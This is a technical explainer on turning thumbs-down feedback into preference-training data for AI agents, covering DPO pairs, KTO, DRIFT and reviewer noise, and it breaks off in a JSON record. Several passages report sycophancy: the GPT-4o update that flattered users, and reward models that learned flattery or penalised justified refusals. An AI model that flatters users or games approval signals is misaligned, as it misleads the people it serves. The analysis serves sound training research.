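Telling a model only that its answer was wrong, which is about as much as a thumbs-down conveys, brought roughly a third of the benefit of a full correction. In this experiment, the models used the feedback to revise an answer on the spot and were not trained on it. Still, the result shows that a thumbs-down contains some information but lacks most of what a good correction contains.

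Conversation logs seldom contain a chosen response to complete the pair either. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a dataset of 88,920 ChatGPT conversations in which GPT-4 had labelled users' satisfaction. Users were dissatisfied at some point in about 10,500 conversations, but they went on to get a satisfying answer, a natural candidate for the chosen response, in only 491 of those, or fewer than one in twenty. Even those answers followed a longer prompt that included the complaint, so a developer would have to check that they also suited the original prompt.

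Suppose the agent makes the correct `update_address` call but first writes, "You should have checked the address before ordering," and the reviewer presses thumbs-down because of the tone. If the developer records the sentence and the call as one action, the rejected response includes a correct tool call. A good chosen response would repeat the call and change only the sentence, but the developer can't tell from the click alone whether the reviewer objected to the sentence or the call.

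A thumbs-down alone can identify the rejected action if the button is attached to a single action, and it is some evidence that the action was bad. The log records the information the agent had, but not whether the reviewer judged the action on that information alone. Someone who understands the task has to decide whether a better action existed, and supplying that action always requires a correction. The thumbs-down must also reflect how well the action served the task, which depends on why people press these buttons.

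### Why people press thumbs-down

Even rare mistakes by reviewers matter when the agent is usually right. Suppose that 95% of an agent's actions are good, and that reviewers press thumbs-down on 60% of the bad ones and, by mistake or for some unrelated reason, on 3% of the good ones. The share of thumbs-downs that fall on good actions is then

$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.03}{0.95 \times 0.03 + 0.05 \times 0.60} \approx 0.49$$

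Reviewers who are wrong about only 3% of good actions can still produce a dataset in which almost half of the rejected actions are good. If the agent improves until 99% of its actions are good and the reviewers' error rates stay the same, 83% of the rejected actions will be good. These rates are invented, and few developers know the real ones for their own product.

The errors also have patterns. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta developed the models behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Nie and colleagues trained classifiers to predict users' reactions to a response, including a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They planned to use the predictions as rewards but found several biases that made this unsafe.

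One is delayed feedback. Users often ignored an early clarifying question and gave a thumbs-up to the concrete answer that followed, so the classifier favoured wordy answers over questions. An agent trained on such marks might stop asking which of two orders the customer means, even though asking is what made the later action correct. Another is ending bias. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common, so the classifier came to favour flattery.

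The ratio of positive to negative marks also differed greatly between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation. A classifier could therefore predict a mark by recognising the kind of conversation without assessing the response. The classifiers also relied too much on how satisfied the user had seemed in earlier turns. The shop's customers who want to cancel an order might likewise already be annoyed and mark down everything the agent does, including correct cancellations.

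If a reviewer compared two responses to one prompt, these last two biases would largely disappear, because both responses would concern the same request from the same annoyed customer. Adding a chosen action after a thumbs-down doesn't remove them, since the customer never saw the second action and the first may have been perfectly good.

Nie and colleagues observed these biases in a small study and report few numbers, and most of their examples concern thumbs-up in social chat. The biases are more useful as a list of things to check in an agent's logs than as estimates of how often the clicks in those logs are wrong.

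Han and colleagues, also at Meta, studied a related signal, the heart that users can attach to a chatbot's message. Only about 0.1% of messages received one, so a label of 0 in their data mostly meant that nobody had reacted. They trained a reward model to predict hearts and added it to the rewards for helpfulness and safety. When they gave the heart reward a high weight, users gave 28% more hearts in a live test, but the helpfulness score fell by 16%. The share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. In the training data, messages with "bye" had been twice as likely as average to get a heart, so this looks like the ending bias again.

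The reward model also sometimes penalised justified refusals, since users seldom react warmly to them. Han and colleagues tried to filter out these cases, with little success. This bias is particularly serious for agents. Someone who tries to redirect another customer's parcel will probably press thumbs-down when the agent refuses, and a pair built from that click would teach the agent to help with the theft.

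Han and colleagues also found that a thumbs-down carries information. When a new user's share of thumbs-down was 10 percentage points higher on the first day, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 7% lower. This is only a correlation, but we would not expect it if people pressed the button at random.

A sincere user may also be unable to judge the response. *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026) had participants rate chatbots' advice on abuse through phones, online accounts and similar technology. Their ratings agreed poorly with each other (intraclass correlation below 0.4, where 1 is perfect agreement) and did not differ significantly between answers that experts considered perfect and answers they considered flawed. Participants rated how confident they felt and how difficult the advice would be to follow, rather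 than its correctness, so this is only indirect evidence about thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. But a customer who sees "Your address has been updated" is in a similar position, since the message looks the same whether or not the agent changed the right order.

### Whether user feedback is too noisy to train on

Liu and colleagues tested what happens when developers train on good and bad marks from ordinary users. They had GPT-4o-mini read chat logs and label users' reactions, then trained two 7-billion-parameter models with KTO, a method that accepts unpaired labels. They used two sets of logs, LMSYS and WildChat. On WildBench, a test made of difficult real requests, the results went in both directions:

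| Model | Before training | After KTO, LMSYS | After KTO, WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 26.0 | 21.3 | 24.3 |
| Mistral-7B | −19.0 | −18.8 | 11.7 |

Liu and colleagues also found that users in the logs sometimes praised a model for complying with requests it should have refused.

In this experiment, though, the noise may have come partly from the labelling. *Learning through Discernment* (2026), which trains a small model on users' reactions, shows how difficult such labelling can be. A larger model wrote 6,506 reactions of known types and then classified them. Its instructions were to check first whether each reaction was a clear verdict, so that the small model would learn only from clear ones. It still classified about half of the polite complaints and sarcastic remarks as approval. A thumbs-down button avoids this kind of mistake.

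Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that earlier studies undervalued user feedback because they used language models as judges. They tested such a judge on cases where a revision made with the user's feedback fixed a problem and a revision made without it did not. The judge should have preferred the fixed version every time, but with planted errors and the larger of the two revising models, it did so in 54.6% of cases. With real conversations, it did so in only 34%.

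The result for planted errors is more reliable than the one for real conversations. Human annotators agreed well with the automatic check of whether a planted error was fixed (Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement), but for real conversations the kappa was only 0.24. Users still seem to notice faults that automatic judges miss, so a developer who distrusts clicks and replaces them all with a model's judgments could lose the most useful clicks.

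### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

The best-known failure involving thumbs data came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, changed the system message late on Sunday to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

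OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the GPT‑4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. OpenAI calls this signal often useful and notes that "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong." But user feedback can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the new reward and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

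OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update looked good, but none of those used to decide on its release measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. OpenAI includes thumbs ratings among its measures in such trials, so the same kind of signal was used in both training and testing. A test like that can't reveal that people are rewarding the wrong thing. The same risk applies to a developer who trains an agent on users' clicks and then reports that users press thumbs-down less often.

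OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The update contained several changes, and OpenAI published no experiment that isolated the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. The episode also involved reinforcement learning on a chatbot, where the model generated new responses during training and could be pushed toward whichever earned the most approval. Offline DPO allows less of this because it trains on a fixed set of pairs. But if those pairs favour agreeable responses, DPO will still train the model to be agreeable.

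### Trained reviewers, recorded reasons and a button for each step

Defenders of thumbs ratings can reply that most of these faults come from casual users and badly placed buttons. A company can pay trained reviewers, put a button beside every action and require a reason for each mark. Ganapolsky makes part of this reply in the post, warning that a thumbs-down without context is noise and that the tool must record why the user objected.

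Nie and colleagues at Meta took their main reward from trained annotators and used predicted reactions only to help rank candidate responses for further training. To test how much agreement between annotators matters, they had three annotators judge each pair of responses and trained reward models on the results.

| Labels used for training | Accuracy on one random annotator's labels | Accuracy where all three agreed |
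|---|---|---|
| None (untrained baseline) | 59.0% | 66.8% |
| One random annotator per pair | 60.2% | 71.0% |
| Only pairs with full agreement | 59.0% | 70.9% |

The model learned from training pairs labeled by a single annotator, but its improvement was barely visible on test pairs labeled the same way. It was clear only on test pairs that all three annotators judged alike. For a developer with a limited budget, this suggests getting extra reviews for the test set first. However, the annotators were judging how engaging a response was, and Nie and colleagues caution that tasks with factually right and wrong answers may need stricter agreement in training too.

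A second reviewer also helps when good actions greatly outnumber bad ones. In the invented example with 95% good actions, suppose the developer keeps a thumbs-down only if two reviewers give it independently. The share of thumbs-downs that fall on good actions drops from 49% to about 5%, but the share of real mistakes caught also drops, from 60% to 36%. The improvement would be smaller if the reviewers shared a bias, such as a dislike of refusals.

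Pan and colleagues' method for reward models needs experts to check only a small part of the data. A program uses the experts' labels to estimate how likely each remaining mark is to be wrong, and the loss corrects for these estimated error rates. Some expert labels are necessary because the noisy marks alone are generally not enough to determine the error rates.

Written reasons help too, and they don't have to come from experts. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) trained a model on criticism written in the style of either a professional reviewer or an ordinary user. The user style raised mathematics scores 5.8 points above the original model's, 2.5 points less than the reviewer style did. GPT-5-nano wrote both kinds of criticism, and real users may well be less consistent than its imitation of them.

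A button for each step shows which action the user is judging. Coding agents often offer something similar when they ask permission before running a command. *SWE-WhatIf* counts a refusal at that point as a rejection. The refusal applies to one tool call, and the user decides before seeing the result, so the judgement can't depend on later events. For collecting rejected actions, a refused permission is probably better than a thumbs-down at the end of a conversation.

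With these improvements, the record of the cancelled order might contain the `cancel_order` call, the exact state before it, a trained reviewer's thumbs-down and the reason "wrong tool, the customer wanted a new address". That would be a very good unpaired label. It would become a preference pair once somebody added `update_address(1182, "14 Elm Street")` and checked that this second call was right in that state.

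## Where the chosen action comes from, and training without one

A thumbs-down on `cancel_order` gives the developer a state and a rejected action. The chosen action can come from a reviewer, the rest of the conversation, another run, the agent itself or an expert. If none of these can supply one, the developer can still train on the thumbs-down alone with a different loss, KTO.

### A correction or an edit

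The simplest method is to let the reviewer fix the call. For example, the reviewer replaces `cancel_order(1182)` with `update_address(1182, "14 Elm Street")`, and the program saves the original call as rejected and the edited call as chosen, both under the original prompt. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) builds DPO pairs from edited text in the same way, assuming that an edited response is at least as good as the original.

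The model wrote one response in such a pair and a person wrote the other, whereas in RLHF both usually come from the model. With long prose, DPO might teach the model to recognise human phrasing instead of the correction. This risk is smaller for tool calls because their format is fixed. If an edit changes only "41 Elm Street" to "14 Elm Street", the correction is the only difference between the two responses.

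Editing takes time, and people tend to stop once the result is acceptable. A reviewer who deletes a rude sentence may overlook a wrong order number in the call below it, leaving the error in the chosen response. People also mistype arguments, so a program should check that each edited call is valid.

### An accepted retry

When the agent corrects itself after a complaint and the customer accepts the second attempt, the developer can use that attempt as the chosen action. The developer first has to move it back to the state before the mistake and check that it still fits there.

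Accepted retries rarely work for the cancelled order, because the agent's next attempt will probably be an apology or a new order. They work if the agent asks permission before it cancels, because the customer can refuse and then approve the agent's next proposal, `update_address(1182, "14 Elm Street")`. They are therefore most useful for drafts, searches and refused calls, which leave the order system unchanged.

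They are also rare. Wang and colleagues found only 491, but DPO on those raised a 7-billion-parameter model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares a model's answers with a fixed set of answers, from 37.7% to 42.7%. The model's score on WildBench hardly changed.

### Another attempt that passed a check

Verma takes the chosen action from other runs of the same task. A guardrail marks each step of a web agent's runs as a pass or a fail, and the log records the page's address, the agent's goal and a hash of the page, which is a short code computed from its content. A program groups the steps where all three match. Within each group, it pairs every passing action with every failing one, so three passes and two fails give six pairs. In Verma's example, the agent was supposed to set a high priority, but the failing action set the priority field to "Low".

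The shop's developer could group steps by the goal and the order's record. If another attempt to redirect order 1182 reached the same record and called `update_address`, that call would become the chosen action in the pair. But real customers seldom make exactly the same request twice, so this method mainly suits test environments where the agent can repeat a task.

The page and the goal also don't show what happened earlier in the run. Suppose the shop requires agents to confirm a new address before saving it. One attempt passes because the agent confirmed the address before calling `update_address`. Another fails because the agent made the same call without confirming. Verma's code puts both actions under the passing attempt's prompt, so the partition function cancels. But the guardrail evaluated the failing call against a different history, and the call would be correct under the new prompt.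 The developer needs to compare the full prompts or evaluate the failing action again under the new one. The hash can also be too strict, since a clock on the page can give two equivalent states different hashes.

Verma tests this training stage by checking whether the agent passes the guardrail more often than before. The same guardrail labelled the data, and a pass may mean only that an action broke no rule, so a higher pass rate doesn't show that the agent completes more tasks. A later stage of Verma's pipeline measures task completion.

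### Fresh samples and a judge

If the developer can recreate the state, the agent can propose new actions there. NVIDIA's *DPO with NeMo Customizer*, a guide to part of the company's agent toolkit, automates this. The agent generates several candidates at each decision, a scoring function rates them, and the toolkit pairs candidates from the same turn. Here is what it might do in the state where the agent cancelled the order, with invented scores:

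| Candidate | Score |
|---|---|
| `update_address(1182, "14 Elm Street")` | 0.9 |
| Ask the customer to confirm the address | 0.7 |
| `get_order(1182)` again | 0.5 |
| `cancel_order(1182)` | 0.0 |

By default, the toolkit pairs every two candidates with different scores, which gives six pairs here. In its other mode, it pairs only the best candidate with the worst, here `update_address` with `cancel_order`. The developer can also set a minimum score difference. A minimum of 0.3 would remove the two closest pairs and leave four. One of those four would still have a pointless second look-up as the chosen action and the cancellation as the rejected one, which is correct but not very useful. If all the candidates have the same score, the toolkit makes no pair.

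The good action has to be among the samples. With the log-probabilities invented earlier, the agent would write that exact `update_address` call about once in 160,000 attempts, so four samples would almost never include it. A hint in the prompt can help if the developer removes it from the saved record.

The scores also have to be right, and judge models miss faults that users notice, so a test is better where one exists. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) pairs programs that pass their tests with programs that fail. The shop could likewise run each candidate call in a copy of its order system and check where the parcel would go.

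### An expert's action

An expert can be an experienced employee or a stronger model. Chen and Yuille's Agentic-DPO starts from the expert's action and takes the rejected one from the agent. After a thumbs-down, the developer already has the rejected action, so the expert only needs to choose an action in the logged state, where `update_address` would be the obvious choice. *Bathys* (November 2026), a report on search agents, similarly contrasts a stronger model's runs with failed runs.

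An expert may know things the agent doesn't. An employee who remembers that the customer moved last year might change the address without asking, and the agent would learn to guess from a pair built from that action. The agent also learns from every systematic difference between the expert's style and its own.

### DRIFT: old complaints and new answers

Wang and colleagues developed DRIFT (October 2025) to avoid needing a judge or an expert. The rejected response is one a real user complained about, and the chosen response is whatever the current model writes in its place. They designed it this way because users complained more than twice as often as they expressed satisfaction.

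Training works as follows:

1. The model gets a warm start from DPO on the 491 accepted retries.
2. For each complaint, the current model writes a new response. It sees the whole conversation, including the complaint, and an instruction to improve.
3. DPO makes one pass through the data, with the new responses as chosen and the old ones as rejected.
4. The updated model writes new responses to the same complaints, and training continues with those.

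The main experiments used two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, and compared the method with two others, SPIN and IterDPO. SPIN uses a reply that satisfied a real user as the chosen response and a new response from the model as the rejected one. In IterDPO, the model generates both responses but is given the complaint only for the chosen one. The table gives WildBench scores and AlpacaEval 2 win rates after two rounds.

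| Training | WildBench, 7B | WildBench, 14B | AlpacaEval 2, 7B | AlpacaEval 2, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.7 | 55.1 | 37.7% | 36.7% |
| Warm start only | 49.1 | 54.9 | 42.7% | 40.3% |
| SPIN, 4,000 examples | 37.9 | 44.0 | 20.6% | 18.6% |
| IterDPO, 4,000 examples | 48.9 | 56.6 | 41.2% | 48.3% |
| DRIFT, 4,000 examples | 51.1 | 57.6 | 43.8% | 46.8% |
| IterDPO, 11,000 examples | 46.2 | 51.4 | 35.8% | 32.9% |
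| DRIFT, 11,000 examples | 51.7 | 58.3 | 46.6% | 45.3% |

DRIFT improved both models on both tests and beat IterDPO in seven of eight comparisons. In a longer run with the 7B model, DRIFT's WildBench score peaked at 52.5 in the fourth round and fell to 51.2 in the fifth, while SPIN and IterDPO declined after the first. The gain was smaller on Gemma 3 12B, whose score rose from 60.8 to 61.7 after one round and fell to 60.9 after two.

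Part of the AlpacaEval gain comes from longer answers. On a length-corrected version of the test, the 7B model scored 42.7% after DRIFT with all 11,000 examples, up from 42.1% after the warm start alone, while the 14B model scored 44.9%, down from 45.8%. The 14B model's WildBench answers also became 22% longer.

It is also unclear how much the complaints contributed. The rejected responses came from older versions of ChatGPT, one of which, GPT-3.5 Turbo, scores only 30.0 on WildBench. Qwen's new answers were therefore probably better on average, whether or not anyone had complained about the old ones. A control experiment with ChatGPT replies that nobody had complained about would help settle this. Wang and colleagues did try DRIFT on UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4, not users, scored the responses. The best WildBench gains there were 2.3 points for the 7B model and 4.2 for the 14B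 model, compared with 3.0 and 3.3 with real complaints. The weakness of ChatGPT's old replies may also explain SPIN's poor results, because SPIN trained the models to prefer those replies to their own.

DRIFT doesn't check that the new response is better than the rejected one. Wang and colleagues prove that small training steps improve the model, but they assume that the chosen response is better than the rejected one in enough pairs and that the updates tend to point towards higher quality.

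For the cancelled order, DRIFT would have the agent act again in the same state. If the cancellation was a rare slip, the new action will probably be right. If the agent regularly misreads such requests, it may cancel the order again or make a different mistake. The program should discard any pair whose two actions are identical. Showing the agent the complaint made little difference in chat, where the 7B model still reached 51.0 on WildBench without the complaint and the instruction. The complaint would probably help more with tool calls, since "I only wanted to change the address" practically identifies the right tool.

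### What makes a pair informative

A correctly labelled pair can still teach the wrong thing. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this using bold headings in a model's answers. Before training, Llama 3.2 3B averaged 5.9 bold headings per answer. The researchers then trained it on answers with known numbers of headings.

| Training | Headings per answer |
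|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings in both answers | 6.1 |

SFT moved the model towards three headings, but DPO taught it that more headings were better, and it ended up turning nearly every word into a heading. Any consistent difference between chosen and rejected responses could have a similar effect. If the expert always explains a call in two sentences and the agent uses one, training may produce an agent that writes far more than two sentences before each look-up. Ideally, the two actions differ only in what made the chosen one better.

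The same experiments show that the chosen response doesn't have to be excellent. Geng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on preference pairs written entirely by weaker models. SFT on the chosen responses lowered its average benchmark score from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the pairs raised it from 63.9 to 64.5.

In a larger test, Geng and colleagues started from the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B, took the chosen responses from a 3-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and used no judge. The trained model matched the official Tülu 3 model on a suite of 11 benchmarks. The official data had needed responses from much larger models and about $10,000 of GPT-4o scoring. They found that the chosen responses could be worse than the trained model's own, as long as they weren't much worse. Above that level, the size of the quality gap between the chosen and rejected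 responses mattered most.

This is encouraging for developers who can't get perfect corrections, but it applies less well to a single tool call. Training the agent to prefer "I'll ask a colleague" to `cancel_order` teaches it to be careful, but not to use `update_address`.

The rejected response should be one the model might plausibly write. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization*, note that developers often reject the least probable candidate, which makes the pair too easy to learn much from. They estimate that, at the start of training, a DPO step improves quality in proportion to the difference between the two responses' external scores. The estimate assumes that the two responses change the model's weights in nearly unrelated directions, which is doubtful for two tool calls that share most of their text. Still, it suggests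 pairing actions that differ a lot in quality but are both plausible for the agent. A logged mistake is plausible because the agent made it, but it becomes less relevant as the agent changes.

### Reward margins

A developer with more pairs than the training budget allows has to choose among them. One approach prefers a large explicit margin, meaning that a reward model scores the chosen response far above the rejected one. Another prefers a small implicit margin, which means that the model in training hardly distinguishes between the two. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, point out that these rules often disagree about the same pair, and combine them:

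$$M_{AP} = |r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)| - |\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)|$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score and $\hat r$ is the trained model's implicit reward. The result is high when the reward model's scores for the pair clearly differ but the trained model's implicit rewards don't yet. DPO's implicit rewards are all zero before training, so Huang and colleagues use SimPO's length-normalised version.

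They selected the top 40% of pairs by this measure, about 24,000, and trained two models on them, mainly with SimPO. Training on these pairs instead of a random 40% raised the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 score by 2.5 points for one model and 6.2 for the other. It also raised their scores on Arena-Hard, another test of chat quality, by 4.7 and 7.1 points. Selecting by either margin alone also helped, but less.

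The absolute values in the formula protect against wrong labels. In one pair, the reward model scored an incorrect answer 6.2 higher than the correct one, while the trained model favored the correct one by 5.5. The gap would be 11.7 without the absolute values, making the pair look extremely valuable, but with them it is 0.7, below the average of about 1.3.

This protection can backfire when a person has checked the label. If an agent strongly favours `cancel_order` when a different call is known to be correct, the formula gives the pair a low score, although the pair is badly needed for training. For verified corrections, the version without absolute values makes more sense.

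### Ties

Most developers discard a pair if its two actions are equally good. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) give two examples in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*. Llama 3's developers removed pairs with similar responses, and Qwen2's developers paired only the best and worst of several samples.

Chen and colleagues tested whether this is wise. For each sentence in a translation dataset, a model wrote 32 translations, and an automatic measure scored them. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair. The two with the closest scores formed a near tie, and the slightly better one was the chosen response. Adding the near ties to ordinary DPO training made translations worse in both language pairs they tried, and a similar experiment on summaries had the same result. The ties also kept the model closer to the reference model. This makes sense because,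 if reviewers would split evenly between two responses, the ideal margin is zero and the model should keep the reference model's odds between them.

The alternative is to label ties as ties. Chen and colleagues replaced the Bradley–Terry model with two older formulas that include them. In the Rao–Kupper version, with $m$ for the margin, the chosen response wins with probability

$$\sigma(m - \alpha)$$

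where α sets how large a difference a reviewer needs to notice. They set it to log 3, so that with a margin of zero each response wins 25% of the time and the other 50% are ties. Training on a tie then pulls the margin towards zero. With these formulas, they could add ties without the loss of quality.

For the customer with five orders, starting with 1180 or with 1184 would be a tie. The Rao–Kupper version would encourage the agent to keep its own habit instead of adopting the reviewer's. Dropping the pair is simpler and usually good enough. Modelling ties seems worthwhile mainly when reviewers have already marked many of them.

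### Training on the mark alone: KTO

If nobody can supply a trustworthy chosen action, KTO can use the thumbs-down as it is. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) named the method after Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. In Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, people judge uncertain outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point and are more sensitive to losses.

KTO gives each marked response a value. With $\rho_\theta(y)$ again for the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's, the value is

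$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\, \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho_\theta(y) - \beta z_0\big) & \text{if the mark is good} \\ \lambda_U\, \sigma\big(\beta z_0 - \beta \log \rho_\theta(y)\big) & \text{if the mark is bad} \end{cases}$$

The loss is the average of $\lambda_D - v$ for good ("desirable") responses and $\lambda_U - v$ for bad ("undesirable") ones, where the weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ set how much each kind of example counts. Training therefore makes good responses more probable and bad ones less probable.

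The reference point $z_0$ takes the place of the missing second response. It is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model, which measures how much the policy has raised the log-probability of its own typical responses. A good response counts as a gain only to the extent that its log-probability has risen by more than $z_0$. If training shifts the whole policy, $z_0$ rises too, and the response's value hardly improves.

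Computing $z_0$ exactly would require many new samples, so Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate it from the training batch. They match each prompt with the response to a different prompt, average the log-ratios and replace a negative result with zero. They don't use each prompt's own response because those responses are unusually good or bad examples, with extreme ratios. They treat $z_0$ as a constant when computing the gradient.

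A KTO example has no second response to cancel the partition function, but an exact reference point for each prompt would do the same job. For the best policy, $\log \rho^*(y)$ equals $r(x,y)/\beta - \log Z(x)$, and $z_0$ is the average of this quantity over the policy's own responses. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$\log \rho^*(y) - z_0(x) = \frac{r(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi^*}[r(x,y')]}{\beta}$$

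and $Z(x)$ is gone. In practice, KTO uses a single estimate for the whole batch, so an error remains wherever a prompt's own reference point differs from the shared one.

In KTO's formula, marking a response as good means that its reward is higher than that of the agent's usual response in the same state. But a customer whose parcel is lost may give even the best available action a thumbs-down, and KTO would then make that action less probable.

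Suppose the only example is the thumbs-down on `cancel_order`, with β at 0.1, both weights at 1 and $z_0$ at zero. The loss starts at 0.5. If the call's log-probability falls from −8 to −13, as in the earlier DPO example, the loss drops to 0.378, and `update_address` isn't used in the calculation.

KTO's loss is steepest at the reference point and flattens on both sides. Its gradient therefore shrinks toward zero for responses the model has already learned, and also for responses whose probability has moved far in the opposite direction from their label. DPO's gradient stays large in the second case. A small gradient there is useful if the label is wrong, but it can also keep the model from learning from a rare and difficult example.

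### Weights for good and bad examples

Thumbs data is often unbalanced. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing weights so that

$$1 \le \frac{\lambda_D\, n_D}{\lambda_U\, n_U} \le 1.5$$

where $n_D$ and $n_U$ are the numbers of good and bad examples. If 90% of the marks are good and $\lambda_D$ is 1, $\lambda_U$ should be between 6 and 9. With one good example for every ten bad ones and $\lambda_U$ at 1, $\lambda_D$ should be between 10 and 15.

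The range comes from experiments, mostly on general benchmarks, where producing good answers matters more than avoiding bad ones. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest a ratio below 1 when preventing harm is the priority. That might suit an agent that can cancel orders, although too much weight on bad examples could make it reluctant to call any tool.

### KTO compared with DPO

Ethayarajh and colleagues split preference pairs into separate good and bad examples so both methods could learn from the same data. The table shows accuracy for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on UltraFeedback. BIG-Bench Hard is a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

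| Training | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 39.0 | 46.3 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| KTO, both responses to each prompt | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| KTO, one response to each prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 |

The last row is the most relevant to thumbs-up and thumbs-down data because that model never saw two responses to the same prompt. It still did much better than the DPO model. But DPO barely improved on SFT here, so KTO's 13.5-point lead on GSM8K partly reflects a weak DPO result.

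Across models from about 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO after SFT performed about as well as DPO after SFT. Without SFT, KTO was significantly better on two of the Llama models and not significantly different on the smaller Pythia models. When Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded 90% of the good examples and adjusted the weights, KTO still outperformed DPO on Llama-7B.

"KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization" predicts that DPO will work better when preferences are consistent and contain little noise, and that KTO will work better when the labels are noisy or contradictory. KTO's best learning rate is usually two to ten times DPO's, so a developer who changes the loss without adjusting the settings may get poor results.

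Newer comparisons modestly support KTO. In *Bathys*, KTO produced a stronger and more stable model for search agents than DPO did, so the developers used it between SFT and reinforcement learning. Both methods drew on the same pool of runs, but KTO trained on individual runs and DPO on selected pairs. According to the report, the comparison is between two training recipes and doesn't isolate the effect of the loss.

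*Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* also gave both methods the same pool of passing and failing programs. In one comparison, KTO scored higher on five of seven measures, but no difference was larger than 1.2 percentage points. The choice of loss seems to matter little when a test can reliably sort good responses from bad ones. KTO does not always improve a model when the training data is noisy user feedback. Liu and colleagues found that it lowered Vicuna-7B's score.

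A close relative, binary classifier optimization (BCO), treats the implicit reward as the output of a classifier that separates good responses from bad ones. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) explains that BCO's loss is an upper bound on DPO's, so reducing it limits how large DPO's loss can be. With the implicit rewards of 0.1 and −0.5 after the updates in the earlier example, BCO's loss on the two actions would be 1.12, compared with 0.44 for DPO. Because BCO uses a logarithmic loss, its gradient doesn't fade when the implicit reward strongly contradicts the label. BCO can therefore learn from hard examples that KTO would ignore, but wrong labels also have more influence.

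### When a thumbs-down should go to KTO

It is usually worth writing the correct action if somebody can do so in a few seconds, as with the cancelled order, because the resulting pair trains the model on what to do instead. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends KTO for large amounts of thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from a live product, especially when one rating is much more common than the other or the labels are noisy.

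KTO is therefore a sensible way to train on a thumbs-down when the click clearly refers to one action, that action was probably bad, and nobody can easily find or verify a better one. For example, a reviewer may know that an agent's refund was wrong without knowing what company policy required. KTO doesn't correct for a thumbs-down that is attached to the wrong action or is unfair, such as one given to a justified refusal.

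**The dataset also needs good examples.** With thumbs-downs alone, the loss lowers the probability of every response in the data and doesn't specify what should replace them. No value of $\lambda_D$ in the weighting rule makes up for having no good examples. The loss flattens as a response becomes less probable, but too slowly to give much protection. With β at 0.1 and $z_0$ at zero, the slope falls to a tenth of its starting value only after the response has become more than $10^{15}$ times less probable.

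Tool calls make this worse because a bad call usually contains many correct parts, such as the opening of the JSON format and the right order number. The shared opening cancels in a DPO pair, but in KTO a thumbs-down on `cancel_order(1182)` lowers the probability of the whole call, including the opening it shares with `update_address`. Good tool calls in the data raise the probability of that opening again. Without them, the agent may learn to stop using tools.

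The good examples don't have to answer the same prompts, but they should come from similar situations and use the same tools. Thumbs-ups are one source. Runs with a verified result, such as those where the parcel reached the right address, are often better, although even a successful run can contain a bad step. Unmarked actions are risky to count as good because most users never press either button. The test with 90% of the good examples removed suggests that one good example for every ten bad ones can be enough, at least when the good ones are reliable.

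## How the pair is written in a training file

Most DPO tools take preference pairs as JSONL, a text file in which each line holds one complete pair, so a developer can remove a bad pair by deleting its line. Each line is written in JSON, which puts named fields in curly brackets and lists in square brackets. OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Techniques* (2025) includes a short program that generates 500 pairs, converts each one to JSON and joins them with line breaks. It uses 400 pairs for training, 50 for checks during training and 50 for a final test.

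### The cancelled order in Hugging Face's format

Hugging Face's *Dataset formats and types* describes the records that TRL, the company's training library, accepts. A record can hold plain text or a list of messages. Agent records need messages because each message has a role that identifies its source: `system` for the operator's instructions, `user` for the customer, `assistant` for the model and `tool` for the result of a tool call.

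Here is the complete record for the cancelled order, with line breaks added for readability. In the file, it is a single line.

```json
{
  "prompt": [
    {"role": "system", "content": "You are the shop's customer-service agent."},
    {"role": "user", "content": "Please send order 1182 to 14 Elm Street instead."},
    {"role": "assistant", "tool_calls": [{"type": "function", "function": {
      "name": "get_order", "arguments": {"order_id": 1182}}}]},
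    {"role": "tool", "name": "get_order",
     "content": "{\"order_id\": 1182, \"status\": \"processing\"}"}
  ],
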